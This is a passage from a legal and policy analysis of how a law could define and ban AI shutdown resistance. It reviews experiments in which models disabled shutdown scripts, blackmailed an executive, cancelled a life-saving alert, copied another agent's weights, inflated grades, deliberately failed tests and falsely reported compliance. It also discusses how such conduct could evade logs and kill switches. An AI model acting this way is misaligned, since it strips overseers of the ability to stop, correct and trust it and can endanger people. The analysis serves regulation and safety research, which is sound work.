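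A valid signature proves only who held the key, so the register matters too. But a signature does remove the excuse that the model doubted the order was genuine. In the trials based on real developers' sessions, about 61 per cent of the failures to stop came after the model had asked for a check and received confirmation that the order was genuine.

Instructions can also conflict. If the system prompt told the invoice agent to finish all 400 invoices whatever happened, the company could argue that the agent was following its orders. A rule could prevent this argument by ranking a valid shutdown instruction above every instruction about the task. Only someone with authority over the shutdown, such as a safety engineer, could then cancel it. The evidence would be the full system prompt, every later message, and a written order of precedence. The company wrote the prompt, so the rule could fairly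 apply to it even when the agent did exactly what the prompt required.

### Conduct, from weak to strong

The list below runs from conduct that may have nothing to do with the shutdown to conduct that is hard to explain except as resistance to it. It doesn't rank the conduct by harm. An agent that silently keeps sending payments can do more damage than one that tries to copy itself and fails.

1. **Continuing to work.** A definition that required an open refusal would miss most cases. In the runs without signatures, Biyani and colleagues found 502 failures to stop, and in 385 of them the model neither stopped nor recorded a refusal or postponement. It usually just went on with the task. The trouble is that a crash, or a command already under way, can look much the same in a log. A time limit deals with most of this: new work that the system starts after the limit counts, and a garbled reply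 with no further work does not.

2. **Delaying to finish a task.** Some delay is sensible, since stopping halfway through writing a file can ruin it. But nearly every task has a last step that seems worth finishing. Kimi K3 checked one order, learned that it was genuine, and still postponed the shutdown because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". The operator should decide how much time is reasonable, before the shutdown, and anything longer should count. The label that a system puts on its reply is a poor guide. In the trials based on developers' sessions, 18.5 per cent of the failures that the researchers classified by reason were replies that agreed to stop but selected "defer".

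3. **Arguing against shutdown.** *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) uses a definition of resistance that includes pleading, bargaining, asking for a backup, and stating a wish to avoid shutdown. There is a case for this breadth, because a persuasive system might never need to touch the off switch. But an objection can also contain something the operator needs to know, for example that a payment is half made. If objections were illegal, developers would have a reason to train systems to keep quiet about such problems. Argument alone should not count if the system stops on time.

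4. **Deceiving the operator.** An agent that reports "stopped" while it is still running may prevent a shutdown more effectively than one that refuses, because the operator stops trying. On the other hand, models make false statements by mistake all the time. A false report should count if it concerned the shutdown, could have led the operator to leave the system running, and contradicted something the model had already read. All three can be checked against the log. Whether the law should also require an intention to deceive is a separate question.

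5. **Disabling the mechanism.** This is worse than ignoring one order, since it can defeat later orders as well, and nobody may notice until they need the switch. Perez gives an example from before AI agents: in 2017 investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant, written to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it had shut the plant down by accident. The main argument against counting every such change is that agents often have the job of editing scripts, and one may delete a shutdown script while clearing out old files. If the agent had read the notice and the script before changing it, that explanation is much weaker.

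6. **Threatening a person.** Models in some experiments have tried to blackmail the executive who planned to replace them. The switch still works in such a case, but the person may be too frightened to use it. The difficulty is telling a threat from a warning. "If you stop me now, the suppliers won't get paid" is a warning, and possibly a useful one. "If you stop me now, I will publish your emails" is a threat, because the harm depends on what the system itself chooses to do. A threat should count even if the person ignores it and shuts the system down.

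7. **Copying itself elsewhere.** Once a copy is running on another machine, stopping the original no longer stops the system. Companies do keep backup copies of software, though, and many programs start a replacement automatically when one copy fails. Copying should count if it follows an order or notice, goes somewhere the operator has not approved, and produces something that can run. A request for a backup, which *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* would include, is only a request.

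### Hard cases

A model that objects to an order to stop, but still stops in time, has not resisted. Neither has a model whose objection convinces the operator to cancel the order. There is no longer an instruction to defy, and a person with authority has made the decision, as should happen. Persuading the operator with a falsehood or a threat does count as resistance, because the model's interference then produced the decision.

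Perez notes that a halted system can leave behind tasks it has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent. If the invoice agent set up a nightly payment run on Monday and stopped itself when ordered to on Friday, but the payment run continued, the shutdown would be incomplete even though the agent had not obstructed it. The operator would have needed a better way to find and cancel the job. The agent would be interfering, however, if it created the job after the order so that the work would continue without it.

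An inspector can tell these apart by comparing a list of running processes and scheduled jobs made before the order with one made after the shutdown. The agent's own reply is not enough. Biyani and colleagues counted a reply of "terminate" as a stop in their trials, but they caution that it doesn't show that any process shut down for good.

Some experiments have tested whether models protect another AI system from shutdown. Most definitions would not cover this because they refer to a system's own shutdown. A ban should probably include it, since the operator loses control of a running system either way. Drafters should add "or the shutdown of another AI system" to the second half of the definition, which covers interference, but not to the first half. An agent that continues its own work while someone shuts down another system has received no order to stop, and it should have no duty to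 help with the shutdown.

Refusing an order from an intruder is not resistance, because the order was never valid. The harder case is a system that mistakes its real operator for an intruder. On the command-line tasks, models most often said they did not stop because the request looked suspicious. Most of these replies came from Qwen, and few of them used the signature check. Doubt is a good reason to take a few seconds to check, but it should stop being an excuse once the check confirms the request is genuine, or once the system has had time to run the check and hasn't.

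A shutdown rule for medical devices and power grids needs more than a time limit, because a controller that cuts out at once could leave a patient without air or a city without electricity. Perez describes how the law deals with the same problem in chemical plants. Trained operators shut the plant down in a set order, and even when an American court halts work at a dangerous workplace, the statute requires that the work end "in a safe and orderly manner".

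The same principle could apply to an AI controller. If engineers have written the shutdown sequence in advance, and it allows four minutes for a nurse to connect a manual pump, the controller is still obeying when it takes those four minutes. It disobeys if it adds a delay of its own, however good the reason sounds, because any system could claim that stopping is dangerous.

This rule will sometimes give a bad result. A grid controller might detect an overloaded line that the engineers didn't anticipate, and stopping on schedule could then cause a blackout. It could report the danger and ask for more time, but an operator may not answer quickly enough. For the few systems where an abrupt stop could kill people, the written sequence should include a default for when no answer comes in time, such as holding the current settings and taking no new action. An invoice agent should stop by default.

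Finally, suppose the company divides its 400 invoices among 50 agents and orders them all to stop. Forty-nine do, but one disables the shutdown script and keeps going. The rate of resistance is 2 per cent if we count agents, but 100 per cent if we count shutdown orders, since the company gave one order and it failed. The second figure fits a ban better because the operator wanted the whole system to stop. The company still needs each agent's log to find the faulty agent and check that the order reached it. If a coordinating agent received the order and didn't pass it on, the coordinator may have resisted, but the other agents that kept working did not.

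### What emergency-stop rules for machines can and cannot add

Engineers have worked on a simpler version of this problem for decades. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard ISO 13850, requires that a single human action start an emergency stop. The stop must override all other functions, and no start command may work on the stopped operations until somebody deliberately resets the stop. The person at the button should not have to think about the consequences first. The designer must make sure that stopping creates no new hazard, if necessary by building in a shutdown sequence.

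The EU Machinery Regulation turns similar principles into law. According to ABB, a maker of industrial equipment, it replaces the existing directive on January 20, 2027. The text on EUR-Lex requires an emergency stop to halt the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". The clause sets no time limit, and a single figure would hardly suit both a lathe and a cable car. The controls must also be able to stop related equipment, comparable to the scheduled job, if leaving it running would be dangerous.

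One line of the Regulation comes close to banning shutdown resistance: a machine "shall not be prevented from stopping if the stop command has already been given". As under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the cause doesn't matter, so the line applies to a jammed relay, a programming error and a controller that works against the stop.

Perez notes that machinery standards distinguish between cutting the power immediately and making a controlled stop before cutting it. Software could have an equivalent of the controlled stop. An agent might get 30 seconds to save its files, after which a separate program would end the process and cancel the agent's access to other systems, whether or not the agent had cooperated.

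In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026), Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, suggests another approach. Each data-centre chip would run only while it kept receiving a message, perhaps once a minute. To shut the system down, the authorities would stop sending the message. This gives a regulator a definite time limit for the shutdown, but it also gives a capable agent a reason to forge the message.

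A test based on results works best when everyone knows where the machine is. Nitzberg contrasts a factory, where one switch shuts off everything, with AI, where a kill switch is still partly an aspiration. Even cutting the electricity may not be enough. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power. It adds that the authorities might struggle to find the right building.

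A more basic weakness is that the machine rule applies only from the stop command onward. As Perez puts it, a train resists stopping only through momentum, but a capable agent can study the stop mechanism and act to defeat it. It can do so days before anyone gives the command. Like Article 14, the machine rule also does not cover failed attempts to disable the switch.

The Machinery Regulation covers part of this. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software from corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software. The regulation forbids changes to the machine's settings or rules that could lead to a hazard, including changes the machine generates itself. If a machine can change its own behaviour, the manufacturer must also make it possible to record data about safety decisions made by software, and must keep that data for a year.

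An AI law could borrow the idea by forbidding any unauthorised change to a shutdown mechanism, whether or not a shutdown is planned. An inspector could compare the script with an approved copy. The rule would cover the invoice agent without anyone having to decide whether the notice it read was an order. It would also cover an agent that found the script on its first day and disabled it just in case.

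A rule against tampering with the shutdown script would not catch an agent that persuades its operator never to order a shutdown. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent would look fully compliant in their tests. It would also pass a machine inspection, because the shutdown button works and nobody has pressed it. Any evidence would be in the agent's earlier conversations with its operator, so a regulator would need those records as well as the shutdown log.

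## What the shutdown experiments found

The invoice agent is invented, but researchers have seen real models do something similar. Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave language models easy maths problems and told them partway through that their machine was about to shut down. Several models disabled the shutdown script and continued with the problems.

### Maths problems and a shutdown script

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models. Each model worked as an agent on a series of problems, running a short command to request the next one. Partway through, the model saw a notice that its next request would run a script to shut the machine down. It could comply by making the request, or resist by first rewriting or disabling the script.

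According to Thorstad, Palisade counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems. A model that tried to disable the script and failed therefore got the same score as one that never tried. In Bouke's formula, the experiment measured e, the chance that a model both tries to resist and succeeds, rather than a, the chance that it tries. Palisade's rates are, if anything, too low for a regulator who wants to count attempts.

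In the first runs, in May 2025, the instructions did not mention shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs and its codex-mini in 30, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 9 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). Palisade then added the words "allow yourself to be shut down". The Google and Anthropic models now complied every time, but three OpenAI models still sabotaged the script in some runs, according to Palisade's blog post *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025).

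Later runs included newer models. According to Thorstad, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time without an instruction to allow shutdown. Adding that instruction to the user's message cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent of trials. Schlatter and colleagues found that models resisted up to 97 per cent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

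The models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. This surprised the researchers, because OpenAI says it trains its models to rank the developer's instructions above the user's. It should also worry drafters, because a company that wants shutdown orders to outrank every task would naturally put that rule in the system prompt, where these models were less likely to follow it.

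The models' explanations were poor evidence of why they resisted shutdown. Some models admitted the sabotage and said they had needed to finish the task. But one said it had "followed the developer instructions to override shutdown", when it had been told to allow shutdown. In other cases, a model said it had ignored the instruction to allow shutdown because it came only from a user, yet *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* records that the same model resisted more often when the developer gave the instruction. A court should be slow to accept such explanations, whichever side they help.

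### Did the models misunderstand?

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda offered a simpler explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had instructions both to solve all the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent this, but nobody had told them which instruction took priority.

To check this, they built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They scored it more strictly than Palisade did, counting the model as compliant only if it requested the next problem immediately after the notice. They ran 1,000 trials of each version.

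| Version of the test | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Instructions did not mention shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions said to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instructions said that allowing shutdown came before everything else, and that the model should keep requesting problems | 100% |
| The same, but the model would also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| The shutdown instruction came only after the model had finished the task | 100% |

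In the other 93 per cent of cases, the model often tried to submit its answers early or save its work, which few people would call resistance. Some failures in the second version were more serious, because the model tried to rename the shutdown script or remove the permission to run it.

The clearest instructions also worked on two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. Neither tried to avoid shutdown in 500 trials, even when threatened with replacement. Google DeepMind concluded that this test gives little evidence of a drive to survive, though it does not rule one out.

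Gemini's written reasoning supported the same interpretation, as it often included the question of whether the notice was part of the puzzle. In the comments on the post, a reader objected that the instructions had not been very ambiguous, arguing that someone taking a quiz who has been told to hand over the pen if anybody tries to take it would not hide the pen. One of the post's authors replied that an escape room was a closer comparison. If a voice in the room warns that taking the key will end the game early, a player may reasonably assume that getting around the warning is the real challenge.

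However, a model's written reasoning does not prove its motive, and *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* warns that such explanations often don't reflect the model's actual reasoning. The trials with different instructions are better evidence because changing the instructions changed what the model did.

These trials have two weaknesses. First, the wording that produced full compliance both ranked the instructions and told the model how to comply. Some of the earlier failures may have come from a model that would have stopped if told to request another problem, but that can't excuse a model that disabled the script. Second, the trials left out Grok 4 and codex-mini, the models that resisted most in Palisade's trials.

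Palisade had also tried clearer wording. One version told models to allow shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", but codex-mini still prevented it in 47 per cent of tests. Thorstad reports that Grok 4 still prevented shutdown in 67 per cent of tests after a similar clarification. Adding that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction" reduced that rate to 2 per cent. Google DeepMind also found some remaining non-compliance when it tried Palisade's wording in its own test.

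The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Palisade's title attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks, not a wish to survive, and its team said it could not be certain why the models acted as they did. The team did find one hint of a wish to survive, as resistance rose when the prompt warned a model that the machine held its only copy and that it would "never run again". But the researchers thought the models had probably recognised the warning as fiction.

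Palisade's data support the claim that some 2025 models disabled a shutdown mechanism after being told not to. Google DeepMind's data support the claim that, for three models in one environment, competing instructions explain most or all of the problem. Both claims can be true. Even if an unclear prompt is the cause, the operator still has an agent that disables its off switch, and operators often write unclear prompts.

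Thorstad adds that the problem lies largely with one model out of thirteen, on one harmless task, so the study could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is a fair answer to a prediction about AI in general, but it would not help the maker of that one model, since a regulator brings a case against a particular system.

### Blackmail to avoid replacement

Anthropic's 2025 study, *Agentic Misalignment*, tested a different form of resistance, blackmail. The researchers placed 16 models from several developers inside a fictional company, with access to its emails. A model could learn from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. It could then accept the replacement or threaten to reveal the affair.

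*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96 per cent of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In a more extreme version, the executive was in mortal danger, and most of the models were willing to let him die by cancelling the emergency alert that would save him. LawAI, a legal research institute, puts DeepSeek-R1's rate at 94 per cent and notes that only Claude Sonnet 3.7 always accepted its replacement.

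Anthropic's researchers acknowledged the main weakness of their experiments, which was that they had forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm", as Nolan quotes them, whereas a real system could usually object, ask a question or write to somebody else. They called the lethal version "extremely contrived". Uuk and colleagues add that a model with only one way to protect its goal may be solving the immediate problem rather than trying to preserve itself. They also note that some models argued from the company's interests instead of their own.

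A lawyer could rightly answer that having few options does not excuse a person who commits blackmail. But a regulator usually wants to know what a system will do in ordinary use, and a test with two options gives little information about a workplace with twenty. The 96 per cent figure shows that Claude Opus 4 would resort to a threat under those conditions, not that 96 per cent of attempts to replace the model would have ended in blackmail.

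According to Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Google DeepMind reported in March 2026 that earlier findings of blackmail and sabotage came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Without that emphasis, the risk fell to almost nothing, and businesses' real prompts rarely included such language. A benchmark described in *Instrumental Choices* (2026) produced a compatible result. Agents seldom broke a rule to complete a task, and making the forbidden shortcut more useful increased violations more than raising the stakes or threatening the agent's existence did.

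In a legal test, the prosecution should therefore have to produce the whole prompt. A company accused based on a blackmail test could fairly ask whether its customers ever write similar prompts.

### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, examined whether a model would protect another model from shutdown. It covers eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Nobody told the models to protect anything. They were given a routine task and learned from company files or a stored memory that they had worked with another AI agent before.

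In one scenario, the model had to grade the other agent's work, which the researchers had made bad enough to fail. A low score would lead to that agent's shutdown. The model could grade honestly, inflate the score, or open a settings file and switch off the shutdown mechanism. In another scenario, the model had to move recent files off a server before the company scrapped the server. The other agent's weights were too old to qualify, so a model that followed its instructions would leave them behind.

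Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when the other agent had been a good partner. Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights to another server in up to 97 per cent of trials, and in one trial it changed the date on the file to make it meet the rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused to do the task, called the shutdown unethical and asked for an appeals process.

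Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown mechanism more often when it knew of another agent, in 31 per cent of trials compared with 1 per cent when it did not. Testing a system on its own could therefore miss resistance that appears once a customer runs several agents together.

These are the highest rates from a large set of conditions, and the averages are lower. *Peer preservation in LLMs* independently repeated part of the study with five models. It confirmed that models bend the rules for other agents, and do so more for good partners, but could not confirm the size of the effect. Its results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than twenty.

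When the original researchers ran Gemini 3 Flash again with an unchanged set-up, they also got figures that differed from those they had published. The replication team suspects that Google had changed something on its side. This would be a serious problem in court, because if a company can alter a hosted model at any time, both the defence and the regulator may be unable to repeat the regulator's test. Somebody would have to preserve the exact version that the testers used.

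The original researchers suggested to Fortune (2026) that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". The replication favours the first explanation. When the team replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job, the models protected the human about as much. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) stresses that "peer-preservation" describes only what the models did, not their intent.

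A ban that covered interference with another system's shutdown would apply to Gemini 3 Flash's change to the settings file and to an inflated grade that misled the operator. It should not apply to Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal, because the operator could still shut the other agent down and knew that the model had declined to help.

### Tests of current models

Developers have since replaced nearly all of these models. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested newer models and give very different impressions.

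Biyani and colleagues sent agents stop messages partway through their work, signed so that the models could check them. The table shows how often each model failed to comply. Each figure is based on 3,000 trials.

| Model | Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) | Real developers' sessions (SWE-chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
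| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

Models failed more often in some conditions than the averages suggest. In the developers' sessions, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2 per cent of the plainest messages, which told it to stop now. Kimi failed to comply with 7.4 per cent of the messages that announced an emergency elsewhere in the company. Failure rates also varied with timing, but not in a consistent direction. DeepSeek's failure rate while repairing software rose from 1.6 per cent at the start of a task to 6.1 per cent near the end. Qwen's failure rate on the command line fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent, largely because it stopped describing the request as suspicious.

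The tests behind Grok 4.6's near-perfect record and Grok 4's 72 per cent are too different to show that xAI has solved the problem. Palisade put the shutdown script where the model could edit it, while Biyani and colleagues gave the models nothing to disable. Biyani and colleagues also tested only goals given in the models' instructions, and they note that a model with a harmful goal left over from training might resist more.

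Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, tested 15 models in 142 multi-turn scenarios. A simulated person asks an agent to deal with a problem, and the agent learns from its tools that the right solution would get it shut down, replaced, restricted or retrained. The person then leaves the decision to the agent. In one scenario, a hospital pharmacy's agent has to report a fault in its own dose checks.

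The agents showed what the researchers call self-preservation in 26.4 per cent of 6,944 trials. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, at 64 per cent. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 61 per cent, while the larger Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates.

Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. It failed to obey at most about 1% of signed orders, but preserved itself in nearly two thirds of the *SurvAIval* trials. These figures are compatible because the operator gave a clear order in the first test and left the choice to the agent in the second. A regulator who reported only one figure would mislead a court. The comparison supports Rajamanoharan and Nanda's view that a clear instruction makes a great difference.

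*SurvAIval* also uses a much broader definition than a ban should, counting agents that merely hesitate or protest before complying. In 70 per cent of the cases it counted, or about 18 per cent of all trials, the right outcome did not happen. Even some of those would not be violations. Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back to the human in 43 per cent of its cases, which many operators would prefer. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol mostly objected openly, and the researchers recorded no deception or tampering in their cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted covertly in 55 per cent of its cases and interfered directly in 46 per cent.

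Zhang and colleagues found some evidence about causes by changing the scenarios. The agent blocked the right outcome in 24 per cent of trials when it faced permanent deletion, and in 12 per cent when it faced restriction instead. Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24 per cent of trials when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5 per cent when the score changed nothing. But agents were at least as ready to save an ordinary software tool from a cost cut as to save themselves. And when an agent had to delete its own memory, self-preservation rose from 10 to 54 per cent if the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes.

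So some of this conduct protects the agent, and some protects the task or other people. That fits poorly with *Instrumental Choices*, where threats to the agent's existence made less difference. But one benchmark measures whether an agent breaks a rule to finish a task, and the other measures whether it avoids its own deletion.

The most useful finding for investigators is that an agent can appear to have complied when only the conversation is read. In 35 per cent of the cases, the agent promised to take the required step and never did. In another 9 per cent, it falsely said it had taken the step. A log of commands is not always enough either, because in 13 per cent of the cases the agent used the right tool but changed what it submitted, for example by leaving the important part out of a report.

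One AI model played every human in these scenarios, and other AI models judged the results. The main judge agreed well with human reviewers on the trials that both rated, and they disagreed mostly over mild cases. A court would want a person to review any trial that decided the outcome.

### The experiments as evidence of a violation

The definition proposed earlier covers working past the deadline after a valid order and interfering with a shutdown after an order or notice. If a regulator accused a company under that definition and offered one of these experiments as evidence about the model version the researchers tested, the experiment would at best prove what that version did in the test, not what it did on a customer's machine.

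| Experiment | What it would help to prove | What the company could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Schlatter and colleagues, no instruction about shutdown | The model disabled a shutdown script after notice | Nobody had ordered it to stop, and its instructions were to finish |
| Schlatter and colleagues, explicit instruction to allow shutdown | The model interfered although its instructions forbade it | The rate depended heavily on the wording and its place in the prompt |
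| Google DeepMind | Mainly helps the defence: clear instructions ended resistance in three models | The regulator could reply that it covers one environment and omits the most resistant models |
| Anthropic's blackmail study | The model threatened a person to prevent its replacement | The test left it almost no other way to pursue its goal |
| *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* | The model tampered with another system's shutdown | The law may cover only a system's own shutdown, and the size of the effect did not fully replicate |
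| Biyani and colleagues | The model did not agree to stop after an order that it could verify | The test recorded replies and proposed actions, not whether a running system stopped |
| Zhang and colleagues | The model blocked a step that would have shut it down or restricted it, sometimes while claiming to comply | The operator had left the decision to the model, so there was often no order to defy |

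## Whether resistance must be intentional

Several arguments the company could make concern why the model acted. They help only if the law makes the reason relevant, which a legislature could do in two ways.

An intent requirement could cover whether the people who built or ran the system intended or foresaw that it would resist, or whether the system itself acted in order to avoid shutdown. If a company programs its software to restart whenever a customer stops it, the company intends the resistance, but the software has no purpose of its own. The invoice agent may be the reverse case, a system that acted to avoid shutdown though no one intended or foresaw it. A developer can also foresee resistance without wanting it, for example when it releases a model that disabled shutdown scripts in the developer's own tests.

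Proof that a system resisted shutdown on purpose can still count against its developer. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, explains that an owner who meant an algorithm to commit a crime is guilty in the same way as anyone who commits a crime with a tool. An owner who didn't mean it may still have been negligent. Showing that the algorithm intended the result doesn't show that its owner did, but it makes it harder for the owner to claim ignorance, and courts sometimes treat willful blindness as knowledge. A company that refused to run any shutdown tests could face that argument.

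### Which words seem to require a purpose

| Words | Text | Whose state of mind they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| "sabotage" | AI Kill Switch Act | The saboteur's, whether a person or a system |
| "subverting" a shutdown mechanism | AI Kill Switch Act; Risk Evaluation Act has "subverts" | The system's, since people seldom call an accident subversion |
| "attempting to subvert" | Risk Evaluation Act | The system's |
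| "a goal that is not a goal intended" | AI Kill Switch Act | Both: the system pursues the goal, and the developer or operator did not intend it |
| concealing an "intention" | AI Kill Switch Act | The system's, since the clause assumes that it can have one |
| "unintended by a developer or operator" | AI Kill Switch Act | The developer's or operator's |

The word "attempting" is the strongest argument for a purpose requirement. A court can point to the result when an agent succeeds in disabling a script, but there is no result if the file system blocks the agent. The ordinary way to identify an attempt is then by what the actor was trying to do. Sanders and Casar also use the word in their summary, but to describe people and companies that attempt to get around the ban.

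The House bill doesn't define any of the words that suggest a system's purpose. The company's state of mind can affect the fine, however, because the Secretary must weigh its "degree of culpability" and any good-faith efforts to comply. Fines can reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

### Objective standards for the people responsible

The Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would avoid searching for a purpose inside the machine. Their argument runs as follows:

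1. Much of the law makes liability depend on intention.
2. Today's AI programs don't have intentions in the way humans do.
3. People could therefore escape liability by using a program to do what they would otherwise do themselves.
4. The best reasons for examining a person's actual state of mind concern human liberty. A speaker who fears punishment for an innocent mistake may stay silent, for instance. A program has no liberty to protect and no such fear.
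5. The law should therefore use objective standards, which judge conduct from the outside.

They propose two such standards. The law should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and should require the people who design, train and use the program to take reasonable care. A court could then presume that the invoice agent meant to stop the shutdown, and focus on whether the company took reasonable care.

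A ban on resistance exposes a weakness in the presumption. If an agent deletes a shutdown script while clearing out old files, the failed shutdown is a foreseeable consequence, so the presumption treats the accident as deliberate resistance. Ayres and Balkin could reply that a careful company wouldn't leave the script where the agent could delete it during a clean-up. That is a good reason to fine the company, but the presumption still wouldn't help a regulator who wants to know whether the model tends to resist shutdown, because it would count every accident as resistance.

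The law professor Salib (2025), in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, objects to holding only humans responsible. He expects laws that do so to start failing as AI systems act more independently, and suggests that the law could place duties on the systems themselves, as it does with corporations. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose an intermediate approach in which courts would use a list of factors to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal rule, without making the system a legal person. That seems enough for a ban on shutdown resistance, since the company can pay the fine and repair the model.

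### Purpose as something testable

Ashton starts from how courts infer people's intent. In an English murder case, the trial judge told the jury that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" to see his intent, so they had to judge it from his words, his acts and the circumstances. Courts could infer an algorithm's purpose in the same way, provided that a definition identifies which evidence matters.

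Under Ashton's definition, an agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, could foresee that its action might cause the result, and aimed to cause it. The aim can be implicit, which requires only that the agent had an alternative it expected to be less likely to cause the result. This makes intent easier for a prosecutor to prove, since an alternative nearly always exists, but Ashton argues that courts already reason this way about someone who points a loaded gun and fires.

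Ashton also covers results that an agent brings about only as a means. An English court once convicted a man who had bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption. His motive may have been admirable, but he still intended to corrupt a public official. By the same reasoning, an agent that disables a shutdown script to finish its invoices intends to prevent the shutdown. A court could use this reasoning to limit the House bill's word "goal" so that it covers necessary means, such as stopping the script to finish the job, but not mistakes, such as opening the wrong folder.

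Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a more exact definition. An agent that takes action *a* intends to cause outcome *o* if guaranteeing that some other action *a′* also led to *o* would make *a′* just as good for the agent. If V is the value that the agent expects, the condition is

V(*a*) ≤ V(*a′*, with *o* guaranteed).

Suppose finishing all 400 invoices is worth 10 to the agent, and having to rewrite the script reduces that to 9. Leaving the script alone means stopping early, which is worth 6.5. If the machine were guaranteed to stay on, leaving the script alone would be worth 10, which is more than 9. By this test, the agent rewrote the script intending to keep the machine on. An agent that deleted the script only to free disk space would fail the test, because leaving the file in place would not free the space even if the machine were certain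 to stay on.

The full definition allows for several reasons at once, and for chance. An agent intends outcomes *o* in circumstances *e* if *o* belongs to a set of outcomes *y*, and *e* to a set of circumstances *w*, that meet three conditions:

- the agent's action *a* causes *y* in *w*;
- guaranteeing that *a′* also causes *y* in *w* would make *a′* just as good as *a*;
- no smaller part of *y* or *w* would be enough to do this.

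With the last condition, Ward and colleagues deliberately exclude side effects, even those the agent knows are almost certain. Criminal law often counts such effects as intended and calls this oblique intent. Ashton's example is someone who bombs a plane for the insurance money and knows that the passengers will die. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton warns that a narrow definition can excuse unacceptable results as unintended side effects. An agent that knew what the script did, and deleted it anyway to free disk space, would meet Ashton's definition of intent but not Ward and colleagues'.

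Nobody can directly observe how much a language model values an outcome, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition of intention. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome if it acts differently when an observer guarantees that outcome. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it answered the question about aspirin. By this definition, GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

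Another of their examples shows how the method can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the extra sentence is at least as likely to have drawn GPT-4's attention to what it was translating, or to have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Ward and colleagues proved that an agent's intentions can be inferred from its behaviour if it makes the best choice however its surroundings change, but they admit that it is unclear how far language models fit that description.

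The practical answer is to test many changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that investigates an odd behaviour by editing the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measuring how often the behaviour recurs. One model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigators renamed two parameters. For their evaluation, the researchers filtered out edits that changed several things at once and behaviours that shifted for no apparent reason. Such tests don't prove that a model has intentions, but they can show which circumstances its conduct depends on.

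### Liability without a purpose

A legislature could drop the mental element and make the company liable whenever its system fails to stop. Ashton places such strict liability at the bottom of the hierarchy of intent because it requires proof only of the harm. The argument for strict liability is that a system still running after an order to stop is equally dangerous whatever the cause. The company chose the model, the permissions and the shutdown mechanism, so it is best able to prevent a failure. The parties would also have no reason to spend months arguing about what the model was trying to do.

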